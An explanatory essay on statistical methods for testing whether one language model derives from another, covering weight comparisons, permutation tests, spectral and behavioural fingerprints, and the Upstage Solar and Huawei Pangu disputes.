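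Sionic AI also checked whether INTELLECT-3 matched GLM only because its developer had left these weights out of the training. More than 90% of the values in the first three layers had changed, which ruled out that explanation.

The corrected scores count against descent, because the one known descendant, INTELLECT-3, kept a correlation near 1, while Solar's is near 0. They don't settle the question, because INTELLECT-3 was only fine-tuned, and much longer training might have changed the normalisation weights more. Sionic AI itself concludes that these weights alone cannot decide whether one model derives from another.

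Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, made the same statistical objection to Ko's figure. According to Digital Today, he also said that the weights in question make up about 0.0004% of Solar, and that the other 99.9996% is therefore completely different from other models. That conclusion does not follow, because Ko's figure did not cover the other weights.

Kim's better evidence was about how Upstage had made the model. On 2 January, in a live-streamed session, he presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. Such records bear directly on the accusation because a model trained from random weights produces gibberish at first and improves slowly, whereas one that starts from GLM's weights can write from the first step.

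Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar's has 196,000 entries and shares about 80,000 of them, or 41%, with the other model's. He said that tokenizers of the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. The overlap is about 53% if measured against the other model's 150,000 entries. A developer can also replace a tokenizer and keep most of the weights, so the tokenizer comparison was a weaker argument than the logs.

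Ko apologised within two days. In a statement quoted in Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends*, he accepted that the similarity of these values alone could not establish shared weights. Upstage stayed in the government project and was one of the three teams left after a further cut in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*).

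### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

An earlier accusation, against Huawei, used a better statistic and is harder to judge. On 30 June 2025 the company released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's components. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper that accused Huawei of upcycling the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, typically by duplicating some of its components, and then training it further.

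*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their attention weights. Attention lets a network relate each token to others in the text, and it uses four tables of weights in every layer, called query, key, value and output. The method computes the standard deviation of each table, which measures how spread out its weights are. These values, listed in layer order, form a curve for each kind of table, and the method correlates one model's curves with another's.

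For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models known to descend from others also had similar curves to the originals. The curves of NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B were almost identical to the original's, and those of a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from its Qwen-1.8B were still very similar to the smaller model's.

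Correlation subtracts the mean, so Yoon and colleagues avoided Ko's mistake, but a related one is still possible. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and two curves that both rise fairly smoothly from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly whatever the reason. Control models are needed to measure how often that happens, and the paper had few. Of the fourteen models it lists, nine came from Alibaba and three were versions of Llama. Correlations within the Qwen family ran as high as 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to the natural variation among models with shared infrastructure and methods. If similar training methods can produce 0.9 without copied weights, 0.927 is not so unusual.

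Bin Adil and Aamir use the statistic as the main signal in their own tool and repeat HonestAGI's benchmarks, which put derived pairs above 0.9. Repeating those benchmarks does not independently confirm that unrelated models rarely score that high. If unrelated models do so more often than HonestAGI assumed, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is larger and the case against Huawei is weaker.

HonestAGI answered its critics in *LLM Fingerprint* by arguing that one or two overlaps might be coincidence but that Pangu had too many. Besides the attention tables, it pointed to similar patterns in the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), the biases (constants that the network adds to its calculations) and the normalisation weights. This would be a strong argument if the overlaps were independent. But a training recipe that shapes the spread of one kind of weight may well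 shape the others too, so these overlaps could share a single source, like the two quirks from one website.

Part of the paper's argument is also circular. Yoon and colleagues conclude that their fingerprint can survive further training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei reported for Pangu. This follows only if Pangu started from Qwen, which the fingerprint was supposed to prove. Pangu's tokenizer also differs from Qwen's. To account for this, Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave random starting values to the tokens that did not match.

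The accusers also had documentary evidence, a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (Zhang, 2025). Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied that it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code but poor evidence that it reused weights, because a team that trained its own model from scratch might have borrowed the same code.

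The lab denied the main charge, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub soon afterwards, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Anyone can download the two models and repeat the calculation, so neither the deletion nor the lack of information about who wrote the analysis refutes it.

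The July 2025 exchange therefore left the question open. Training logs and early checkpoints like those Upstage showed would be direct evidence. Outsiders could also learn more from the published weights, because HonestAGI's method reduces each table of millions of weights to a single number. A test that compares individual weights and is calibrated on many control models would discard much less of the evidence.

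## Evidence in the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the simplest way to test whether one model descends from another is to compare them weight by weight. *HuRef*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, compared LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model from Meta, with other models by treating all of each model's weights as one long list. Models fine-tuned from LLaMA, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, had a high cosine similarity to it, while independently trained models had a similarity of almost zero.

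### Why a descendant's weights line up with its parent's

Two lists of $n$ unrelated random numbers, each averaging zero, typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For seven billion weights, that is roughly 0.00001. Training two networks separately does not make their weights more similar, because nothing connects the five-thousandth weight in one with the five-thousandth in the other. A fine-tuned model starts with a similarity of exactly 1 to its parent, and fine-tuning is usually too short to lower it much.

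A developer could try to train the resemblance away. Zeng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA with an added penalty for similarity to the original. The model's performance fell quickly as the similarity dropped, so disguising a copy this way would make it much less useful.

However, unrelated models sometimes score higher than the random lists. Thakur and Khoury measured 0.089 for Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A much more serious weakness of the raw score comes from how networks store what they have learned.

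### Reordering hidden units

In a feed-forward layer, each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weights and adds up the results. The layer then multiplies each unit's value by an outgoing weight and adds those up to get its output. The table describes a layer with two inputs and three hidden units, each of which replaces a negative value with zero.

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Value for the input (3, 1) |
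|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 6 |
| Unit 2 | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, −1) | −2 | 2 |

The output is $1 \times 6 + 3 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 = 5$. Suppose someone stores the units in the order 3, 1, 2 and moves each outgoing weight along with its unit. The sum has the same three terms in a different order, so the output is still 5, and the two layers agree on every other input. But the stored list of weights has changed from (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, 3, −2) to (1, −1, 2, 0, 0, 1, −2, 1, 3), and the cosine similarity between those lists is −4/21, or about −0.19.

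Each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers has 11,008 hidden units, which can be arranged in so many orders that the number has nearly 40,000 digits. Two developers whose models happened to learn identical units would therefore almost certainly store them in different orders. But someone who copies a model can shuffle its units without hurting its performance. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of fine-tuned versions of four open models, the cosine similarity to the originals fell by more than 0.93 in every case.

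### The permutation test

Zhu and colleagues use the same fact to work out how much similarity chance alone would produce. Their test compares two models, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, in four steps:

1. Measure the similarity $\phi(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ between the models as they are. Any measure will do.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model at random, which gives a copy that computes the same function.
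3. Measure the similarity between this copy and the second model.
4. Repeat the shuffle $T$ times, and count the number $k$ of copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the unshuffled original is.

The result is a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{T + 1}$$

If the second model's developer started from the first model's weights and left the units in place, the original order will fit far better than any shuffled version. If the models are independent, the original order has no special connection with the second model, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $T+1$ versions. With 999 shuffles, if 49 shuffled versions fit at least as well as the original, $p$ is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If none does, $p$ is 0.001, the smallest possible value.

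This reasoning makes two assumptions about how the first model's developer trained it. The first is that the random starting weights are equally likely in any order of the units. The second is that training treats every unit alike regardless of its position, so that shuffling the units and then training gives the same result as training and then shuffling. Standard initialisation and training methods satisfy both assumptions. A developer who gave each unit a different learning rate according to its position would violate the second.

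The test requires no assumptions about how the second model was made, so a company can test a rival's model against its own without trusting the rival's account, and the risk of a false positive stays at the stated level. But the test doesn't limit the risk of missing a real descendant, and a rival who fine-tunes the company's model and then shuffles its units will probably avoid detection.

A p-value of 0.001 means that independent models would produce a result this extreme once in a thousand comparisons, not that the models have a 0.1% chance of being independent. Among 9,900 unrelated pairs, about ten would produce one by chance.

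Testing shuffled copies of the weights would have revealed the error in the first accusation against Upstage. Shuffling normalisation weights leaves their average near 1, so the shuffled copies would have scored about as high as the 96.8% that seemed incriminating.

### A statistic that needs no shuffling

Each shuffle requires a new comparison of the models' weights, so Zhu and colleagues made only 99. With that number, the smallest possible p-value was 0.01. To get stronger evidence, they replaced the shuffling with a statistic whose distribution they could calculate for independent models.

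They compare every hidden unit in a layer of the first model with every unit in the same layer of the second, and then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In a parent and its descendant, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In independent models the pairing is a random order. If $\pi(i)$ is the partner of unit $i$ and the layer has $h$ units, Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

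$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

A perfect pairing gives $r = 1$. With three units that would be weak evidence, since it happens by chance one time in six. With 11,008 units, even a correlation of 0.1 would happen by chance less than once in $10^{25}$ comparisons.

When the models are independent, the p-values of different layers are too, because each layer's units can be shuffled separately. Zhu and colleagues can therefore combine all 32 p-values with Fisher's method, a standard formula that adds the logarithms of independent p-values.

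The tests covered 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The developers' documentation shows that 69 pairs are related and 141 are not, and the tests detected all 69. For the related pairs that included Llama 2 itself, the new statistic gave values below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, about the smallest number the software could represent, while four unrelated models gave values between 0.16 and 0.60.

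Comparing the models' next-token probabilities worked much less well. By that measure, CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two unrelated models did.

Llemma, a mathematics model, was the hardest of the related cases. Its weights had gone through about 750 billion tokens of further training since Llama 2, or 37.5% of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2. The link was still unmistakable, but that doesn't show that a link would survive the 13 trillion tokens Huawei reported for Pangu, about 17 times the further training Llemma received. The 69 pairs are also not independent, since 12 of the 21 models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2.

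Zhu and colleagues applied the same statistic to Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from Mistral. Compared with Llama 2 70B, Miqu again gave a value below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, while the controls, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave 0.571 and 0.539. They conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2. The statistic establishes only that the two are related, so other evidence is needed to show which derives from the other.

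Zhu and colleagues checked for false positives between very similar models by training two copies of Ai2's OLMo 7B on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of the data. Neither the shuffling test nor the new statistic linked them. This suggests that shared training data alone doesn't cause false positives, but the runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Meta used for Llama 2.

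### A test that finds the order for itself

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models with reordered units or different architectures. It relies on the feed-forward layers of most current language models, where each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up". The layer computes one number from each set and multiplies the two numbers. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both sets together, or the output will change.

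The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs up their hidden units twice, first by their gate values and then by their up values. If one model is a copy of the other with its units reordered to 3, 1, 2, both pairings will recover that order and so agree. In unrelated models, the two pairings should agree only by chance. Spearman's correlation measures the agreement.

Zhu and colleagues could not prove that the result is an exact p-value, so they checked it empirically. The values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and every related pair scored close to zero. But 141 pairs are too few to check the scale below about 0.01. A result such as $10^{-61}$, which the test gave for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, is therefore very strong evidence of a link but not a literal probability.

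Zhu and colleagues also tried the test on layers that contained no copied weights. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced its feed-forward layers one at a time. Each new layer was twice as wide, started from random weights, and was trained to imitate the old one. The test still linked every replacement layer to Llama 2, so it evidently responds to close imitation of a single layer as well as to copying. Training a student model on a teacher's text does not force the student to reproduce the teacher's layers one by one, but Zhu and colleagues' experiments don't directly rule out a false positive in that case.

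The second test can also locate copied parts. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta pruned from it, has 28. Zhu and colleagues compared each layer of one model with each layer of the other, 896 pairs in all, and counted a match when the p-value was below 0.0001. At that cut-off, about 0.09 matches would be expected by chance across all the pairs. The matches indicated which layers Meta had kept. Within the first layer, where pruning had reduced 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, the surviving units came from throughout the original layer.

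StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that borrows from Mistral-7B. Applying the earlier statistic to one table of its weights at a time showed that the borrowed parts probably include the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and some of the attention tables.

### Quantities that reordering leaves unchanged

Another approach is to compute something that is the same for every order of the units, so that nobody has to find the right one. In the three-unit layer, multiply each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and add the results:

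$$1 \times (2, 0) + 3 \times (0, 1) - 2 \times (1, -1) = (0, 5)$$

The order of the terms makes no difference to the sum, so the original and the reordered layer both give (0, 5).

HuRef applies this idea to whole models. An attention layer uses its query table $W_Q$ and key table $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. Someone could multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $C$, and $W_K^\top$ by its inverse, and the weights would look quite different while the product stayed the same. They could also reorder the numbers that represent each token, as long as they rearranged the query and key tables to match. If $X$ holds the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens, both changes cancel out in

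$$X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top.$$

HuRef computes three such products and compares them between models. It also uses a trained network to turn the products into pictures of dogs, so that companies could publish a fingerprint without revealing any weights. Related models should get similar dogs, and in a trial, 72 people matched the pictures correctly 94.74% of the time. But unrelated models occasionally get similar dogs too, so the numerical comparison is better evidence than the pictures.

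HuRef works less well after long further training. Some of the same researchers reported this in a later paper, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, which also proposed a replacement. AWM begins with the embeddings of tokens that both models have in their vocabularies. It finds the reordering and changes of sign that best align one model's embeddings with the other's, and applies them to the query and key tables. It then compares the tables with a measure called centred kernel alignment. In its basic form, for two tables $X$ and $Y$ with their column averages subtracted, this is

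$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The measure compares how the rows of each table relate to one another, so rotating or rescaling a whole table does not change it. AWM uses a version that corrects a bias in small samples, and averages the results over all layers. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card.

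The test of AWM used 60 related pairs of models, ten for each of six kinds of change, and 90 unrelated pairs. For each kind of change, the table shows how many of the ten related pairs three methods detected. The cut-off allowed at most 1% of unrelated pairs to be classed as related, which with 90 pairs means none. The first column gives results for the statistic used in the accusation against Huawei.

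| Change | Spread of weights | HuRef | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding images, video or sound | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Upcycling | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Pruning | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Continued pretraining | 3 | 5 | 10 |

All three methods succeed on the first three rows, so it is hard to tell from results on fine-tuned models which method is best. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that most published evaluations concentrate on this easier case and may give a false sense of safety.

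The hardest case of continued pretraining was Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens. HuRef's score for it was 0.57 standard deviations from the average for unrelated models, so HuRef could not distinguish Qwen2.5-Coder from an unrelated model. AWM's score was 135 standard deviations away.

AWM classified every pair correctly, but one related pair scored fairly close to the unrelated ones. Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1-8B, was only 12 standard deviations from the unrelated average, with a similarity of about 3.8%. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%, for two generations of OpenLLaMA. The 90 unrelated pairs also involve only 20 different models. Even 90 independent comparisons without a false positive would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3%, so Zeng and colleagues have not shown that the risk is "near-zero".

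### Spectral methods

A table of weights stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are called its singular values. Spectral methods use them as a fingerprint because they stay the same when someone reorders or rotates the table's rows or columns.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a method that computes the singular values of two products in each attention layer, $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output tables. GhostSpec mainly uses the largest values, because earlier research found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. It then finds the best alignment between the layers of two models, even if one model has more layers than the other.

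GhostSpec's detailed score runs from 0 to about 0.98. Compared with Llama 2 7B, Llemma scored 0.95 and a version pruned to 1.3 billion weights scored 0.89. A copy that had lost 70% of its individual weights before retraining scored 0.97. The unrelated Qwen2.5-7B scored 0, but OPT-6.7b, also unrelated, scored 0.50. That put it almost at the chosen distance threshold, where the formula gives 0.5. The test set had 55 pairs, built mainly around two base models.

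He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduce a model much further, to eight numbers. For each layer they take the 128 largest singular values of the gate table and divide them by their total to get shares $s_i$. They then compute

$$f = \exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i\Big).$$

This is the effective number of directions the table uses. It would be 128 if all the singular values were equal, and close to 1 if one were much larger than the rest. He and colleagues divide the layers into eight groups by depth, average $f$ within each group, and compute the squared correlation between two models' lists of eight averages.

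On a set of 29 pairs, the lowest score was 0.973 for an ordinary derivative and 0.911 for one that had been pruned or quantised. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.229. He and colleagues also assembled a larger set of 120 pairs from 25 checkpoints. But eight numbers that change smoothly with depth can correlate even when the models are unrelated, as can the attention curves used in the Pangu dispute. All 14 unrelated pairs in the smaller set came from different model families or architectures, so they can't be used to estimate how often two models trained separately with one company's methods would look alike. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) criticises existing weight-based methods more broadly for reducing complex information to coarse summary statistics.

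He and colleagues report that their fingerprint survives distillation, citing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score of 0.985 against a Qwen model. This evidence is misleading because the distilled model began with Qwen's weights. The score reflects those weights and provides no information about the teacher, R1.

### Separating descendants from distilled students

Thakur and Khoury tested students that started from fresh weights. Their method relies on residual blocks, which make up most modern networks and add their result to their input instead of replacing it. For each block, they multiply the outgoing table by the incoming one, $M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$. As in the three-unit example, this product does not depend on the order of the hidden units.

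Training gives these products a feature that even unrelated models share, a component proportional to the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury found that this component was useless for identifying relatives, so they subtract it:

$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\, I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $d$ is the width of the table and $I$ is the identity matrix. They call the remainder, scaled to length 1, a centred residual signature. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching blocks. The subtraction serves the same purpose as removing the mean from normalisation weights.

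They tested it on small GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights, which they trained on simple children's stories.

| Relation to the original | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Low-rank adapter added in | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
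| Independent | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The distilled students look exactly like unrelated models, as expected of models with fresh weights. But the experiment is a weak test of this, because it had only three students and distillation raised their agreement with their teachers on the most likely next token by just 1.4 percentage points. A student that imitated its teacher much more closely would be a better test.

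On full-sized models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model and Vicuna scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which was trained on roughly 500 billion further tokens, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with a similar architecture all scored 0.0004 or less, far below even CodeLlama. But the formal evidence is weaker than this gap suggests. Thakur and Khoury call a pair related if it scores higher than every control model, which with $n$ controls guarantees a p-value of at most $1/(n+1)$. With seven controls that bound is 1/8, which is not enough to support an accusation unless one also relies on the size of the gap.

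The method works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width. It could not compare Llama 3.1-8B with the smaller models that Meta pruned from it, but AWM and the second test from Zhu and colleagues can.

Bin Adil and Aamir read only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, always from the same positions, instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes. If a merged model is a weighted average of its parents, its sample is the same weighted average of their samples, so an investigator can calculate each parent's share. If the parents are fine-tuned versions of one base model, the result depends on the small differences between them, so rounding or later training could easily obscure a minor share. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may decline to give a verdict when the evidence is unclear.

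### Canvases from one bolt of cloth

Art historians make a similar comparison with the canvas under a painting. Thread spacing varies slightly across a cloth, and the variations continue along the length of the threads. A computer can count the threads at many points in an X-ray of the painting and show the counts as colours, which produces a pattern of stripes. Johnson explains in *Hunting for Weave Matches* that canvases from the same bolt share this pattern because weaving creates it.

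Johnson and Sethares (2017), in *Canvas Weave Match Supports Designation of Vermeer's Geographer and Astronomer*, found that the canvas weaves of the two paintings match. This supports the art historian Walter Liedtke's view that Vermeer conceived them as a pair, since the canvases of seventeenth-century Dutch pairs often came from the same bolt of cloth.

Older canvas studies were not accurate enough to establish a match, according to *Thread count*, part of RKD Studies' online study of Vermeer's canvases. A thread density measured at only a few places and rounded to a whole number, for example, gives too little information. Several of Vermeer's paintings have nearly identical thread counts but come from different bolts. Reducing a whole table of weights to one number risks the same kind of false match. Comparing hidden units one by one is more like comparing the stripes in the canvases'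 thread density.

A weave match places two canvases close together at some time, which can help to confirm an attribution to an artist and their workshop, according to RKD Studies' *Weave matches*. It does not identify the painter, because someone else could have bought cloth from the same bolt, just as sibling models can come from different companies. Inferring that the cloth came from a single bolt also takes some care. Johnson, Hendriks and Johnson, in *Interpreting Canvas Weave Matches*, examine how commercial suppliers primed their canvas to judge when matching paintings came from one roll.

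Comparing weights to canvas is less useful when there is no match. Rembrandt's canvases come from many different bolts of cloth, and most groups that share a bolt contain only two paintings, so a missing match hardly counts against an attribution to him. But a model made from another's weights began with at least some of them, so finding no trace with a sensitive test is substantial evidence against descent, unless very long training or deliberate disguise could have removed the traces.

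## Evidence in behaviour

An investigator with only black-box access has to compare the models' outputs. This evidence is weaker than evidence from the weights, partly because a network discards information as it computes. In the three-unit layer described earlier, each hidden unit replaces a negative value with zero, so a zero shows only that the original value was not positive. Language models apply similar functions in every layer.

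Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in *Reading Between the Lines* using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation lets someone estimate an unknown quantity. They proved that, for a single unit and under simplifying assumptions, seeing how the output changes with the input gives more than four times as much information about a weight as seeing the output itself. Their method, ZeroPrint, therefore swaps a few words of a prompt for similar ones and measures how much the model's answer changes. The proof does not cover a whole language model, so only experiments can show how well ZeroPrint works.

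Most other methods use the outputs themselves, and make up for the lost information by collecting a lot of them.

### Agreement on the next token

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, count how often two models continue a text with the same token. They draw short prompts at random but avoid any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because nearly every model would add "be". Each model then gives its most likely next token. For $T$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the agreement between a suspected parent $f$ and a possible child $g$ is

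$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f(x_j) = g(x_j)],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

An agreement of 60% means little by itself, since unrelated models often agree too. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure how often the possible child agrees with each of a set of control models, and conclude that it descends from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any control. Suppose it agrees with the parent 60% of the time and with the closest control 55%. If the true rates were equal, chance would give the parent a lead this large about 24% of the time with 100 prompts, about 1% with 1,000, and less than 0.01% with 3,000.

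Each control adds another comparison that could go wrong by luck, so the test also uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits when there are more comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.005, the next no more than 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This keeps the overall risk of a lucky result at 5% or less, but it covers only luck in the draw of prompts. A significant result means that the child really does agree more with the suspected parent than with the controls, and descent is only one possible reason.

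Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections totalling over 600 models, none with more than four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the test's positive verdicts were correct (its precision), and it detected 80–90% of real descendants (its recall).

Using more prompts made the positive verdicts less reliable. In the larger collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With few prompts, the test detects only strong likenesses, which usually come from descent, but with many it also detects weaker ones that have other causes.

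In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later ran the test on 176 models from 16 families. It detected 146 of 160 real descendants and gave one false positive in 2,400 comparisons between a descendant and another family's base model, for a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 91.3%. These results are better than the original ones, but most of the unrelated pairs were probably easy to tell apart, since different families usually come from different developers with different data.

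### Unrelated models with the same training data

The Pythia models are a harder case. The non-profit laboratory EleutherAI trained Pythia-1.4b on a large collection of text called the Pile, and separately trained Pythia-1.4b-deduped on the same collection with the duplicates removed. Neither model derives from the other, yet the Stanford paper *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* found that the two chose the same next token 80% of the time. A model fine-tuned from Pythia-1.4b agreed with it only 77% of the time. Ten control models, from companies such as Meta and Google, scored between 49% and 65%.

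Compared with those controls, the two separately trained models look related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from the Pile, so random prompts might have produced less agreement. Even so, the example shows that shared data can make models more similar than descent does.

Nikolić and colleagues had warned of this problem and recommended controls that resemble the suspected parent. An investigator testing a model that writes computer code, for instance, should include other coding models among the controls. When Nikolić's team used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in their collection of general-purpose models and to below 10% in the more varied one.

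Better controls can rule out a common subject, language or level of ability as the cause of a similarity. Ruling out shared data requires controls trained on the same data, which outsiders can't arrange if the developer keeps its data secret. The developer could train a second model from fresh weights as a control, but would have to pay for the training twice. A shared teacher causes the same difficulty, because the control would have to be an unrelated model trained on that teacher's outputs.

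### Shared wrong answers

Investigators can also improve the questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies manuscript scholars' preference for shared errors to multiple-choice exams. A stemma is a family tree of manuscripts. The paper treats each model as a manuscript, each question as a place in the text, and the model's answer as the manuscript's reading at that place.

The method starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and finds those that the suspected parent gets wrong. It keeps a question only if the parent clearly prefers its wrong answer and still chooses it when the options are reordered, and if an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, rarely chooses it. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The suspected descendant answers each one with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of those 160 answers that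 match the parent's.

In one example, Zhang and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B with its chat version and with Qwen3-1.7B, another Alibaba model, which they class as unrelated. On 40 random questions, the chat version chose the same option as the original on 32 and Qwen3 did so on 21. On the 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10, and 10 is the number expected from guessing among four options.

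The full trial had 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With random questions the figure was 0.75. Using only questions that the parent got wrong raised it to 0.84, and adding the remaining selection rules raised it to 0.97. With a cut-off that misclassified 1% of unrelated pairs as related, the method detected 88% of related ones.

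The table compares the method with two others. For the first column, each model received prompts in its recommended format, which for chat models includes special markup around the user's message. For the second, every model received plain text.

| Method | Recommended formats | Plain text for all |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| Next-token agreement | 0.556 | 0.988 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 0.807 |

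Next-token agreement barely works when the formats differ, because the markup changes which token comes next even if the model's knowledge has not changed. When the formats match, it ranks pairs slightly better than Stemma, but Stemma detects more relatives at the strict 1% cut-off (90% against 82%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nikolić and colleagues, because it uses the raw agreement rate without their control models.

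Choosing rare wrong answers reduces the problem of shared data but does not remove it. Two developers might train on the same website containing a mistaken answer, and testing only one unrelated model is a weak check on how common a mistake is. Zhang and colleagues also count sibling and distilled models as related, so a high score does not show that one model's weights came from the other's. They advise against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation.

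### Habits that nobody chose

Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century Italian connoisseur, attributed paintings by minor details such as ears and hands. Painters think hard about a face or a composition, and imitators study those parts closely. Morelli reasoned that both pay little attention to an earlobe and draw it by habit, and that their habits differ.

A language model's tone, its refusals and the name it gives itself are more like the composition of a painting, because developers train them on purpose and a rival can imitate or replace them. The number a model gives most often when asked for a random one is closer to the way a painter draws an ear, because developers rarely have any reason to choose it.

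In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used such habits to compare 165 models. He asked each one for a random number, letter, colour, animal or city, among other things, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times per question. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 most often answered 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47. The survey cost less than $35.

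Bruckner measured how much two models' answers differed, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The difference was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between two different models. He then assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, which was correct for 59.5% of the models, compared with 18.4% by chance. Excluding the seventeen models in a catch-all group of unrelated developers would raise the figure to about 66%. This is good evidence that families share habits, but an investigator who relied on the nearest neighbour would still be wrong about a third of the time.

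The survey also found a surprising match between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open Qwen model. They were 0.141 apart, about as close as two samples from a single model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The match would justify asking Writer for training records, but it doesn't show how the likeness arose.

Even a habit that nobody chose can change. NVIDIA built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 from a Llama model, but its answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. Bruckner concludes that heavy further training can overwrite the habits of a model's family. The company that runs a model can also affect its habits. Of 34 pairs in which two companies served nominally the same model, ten differed more than some pairs of different models did. One of the companies may have rounded the weights or used an updated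 version, so a mismatch is weak evidence against descent.

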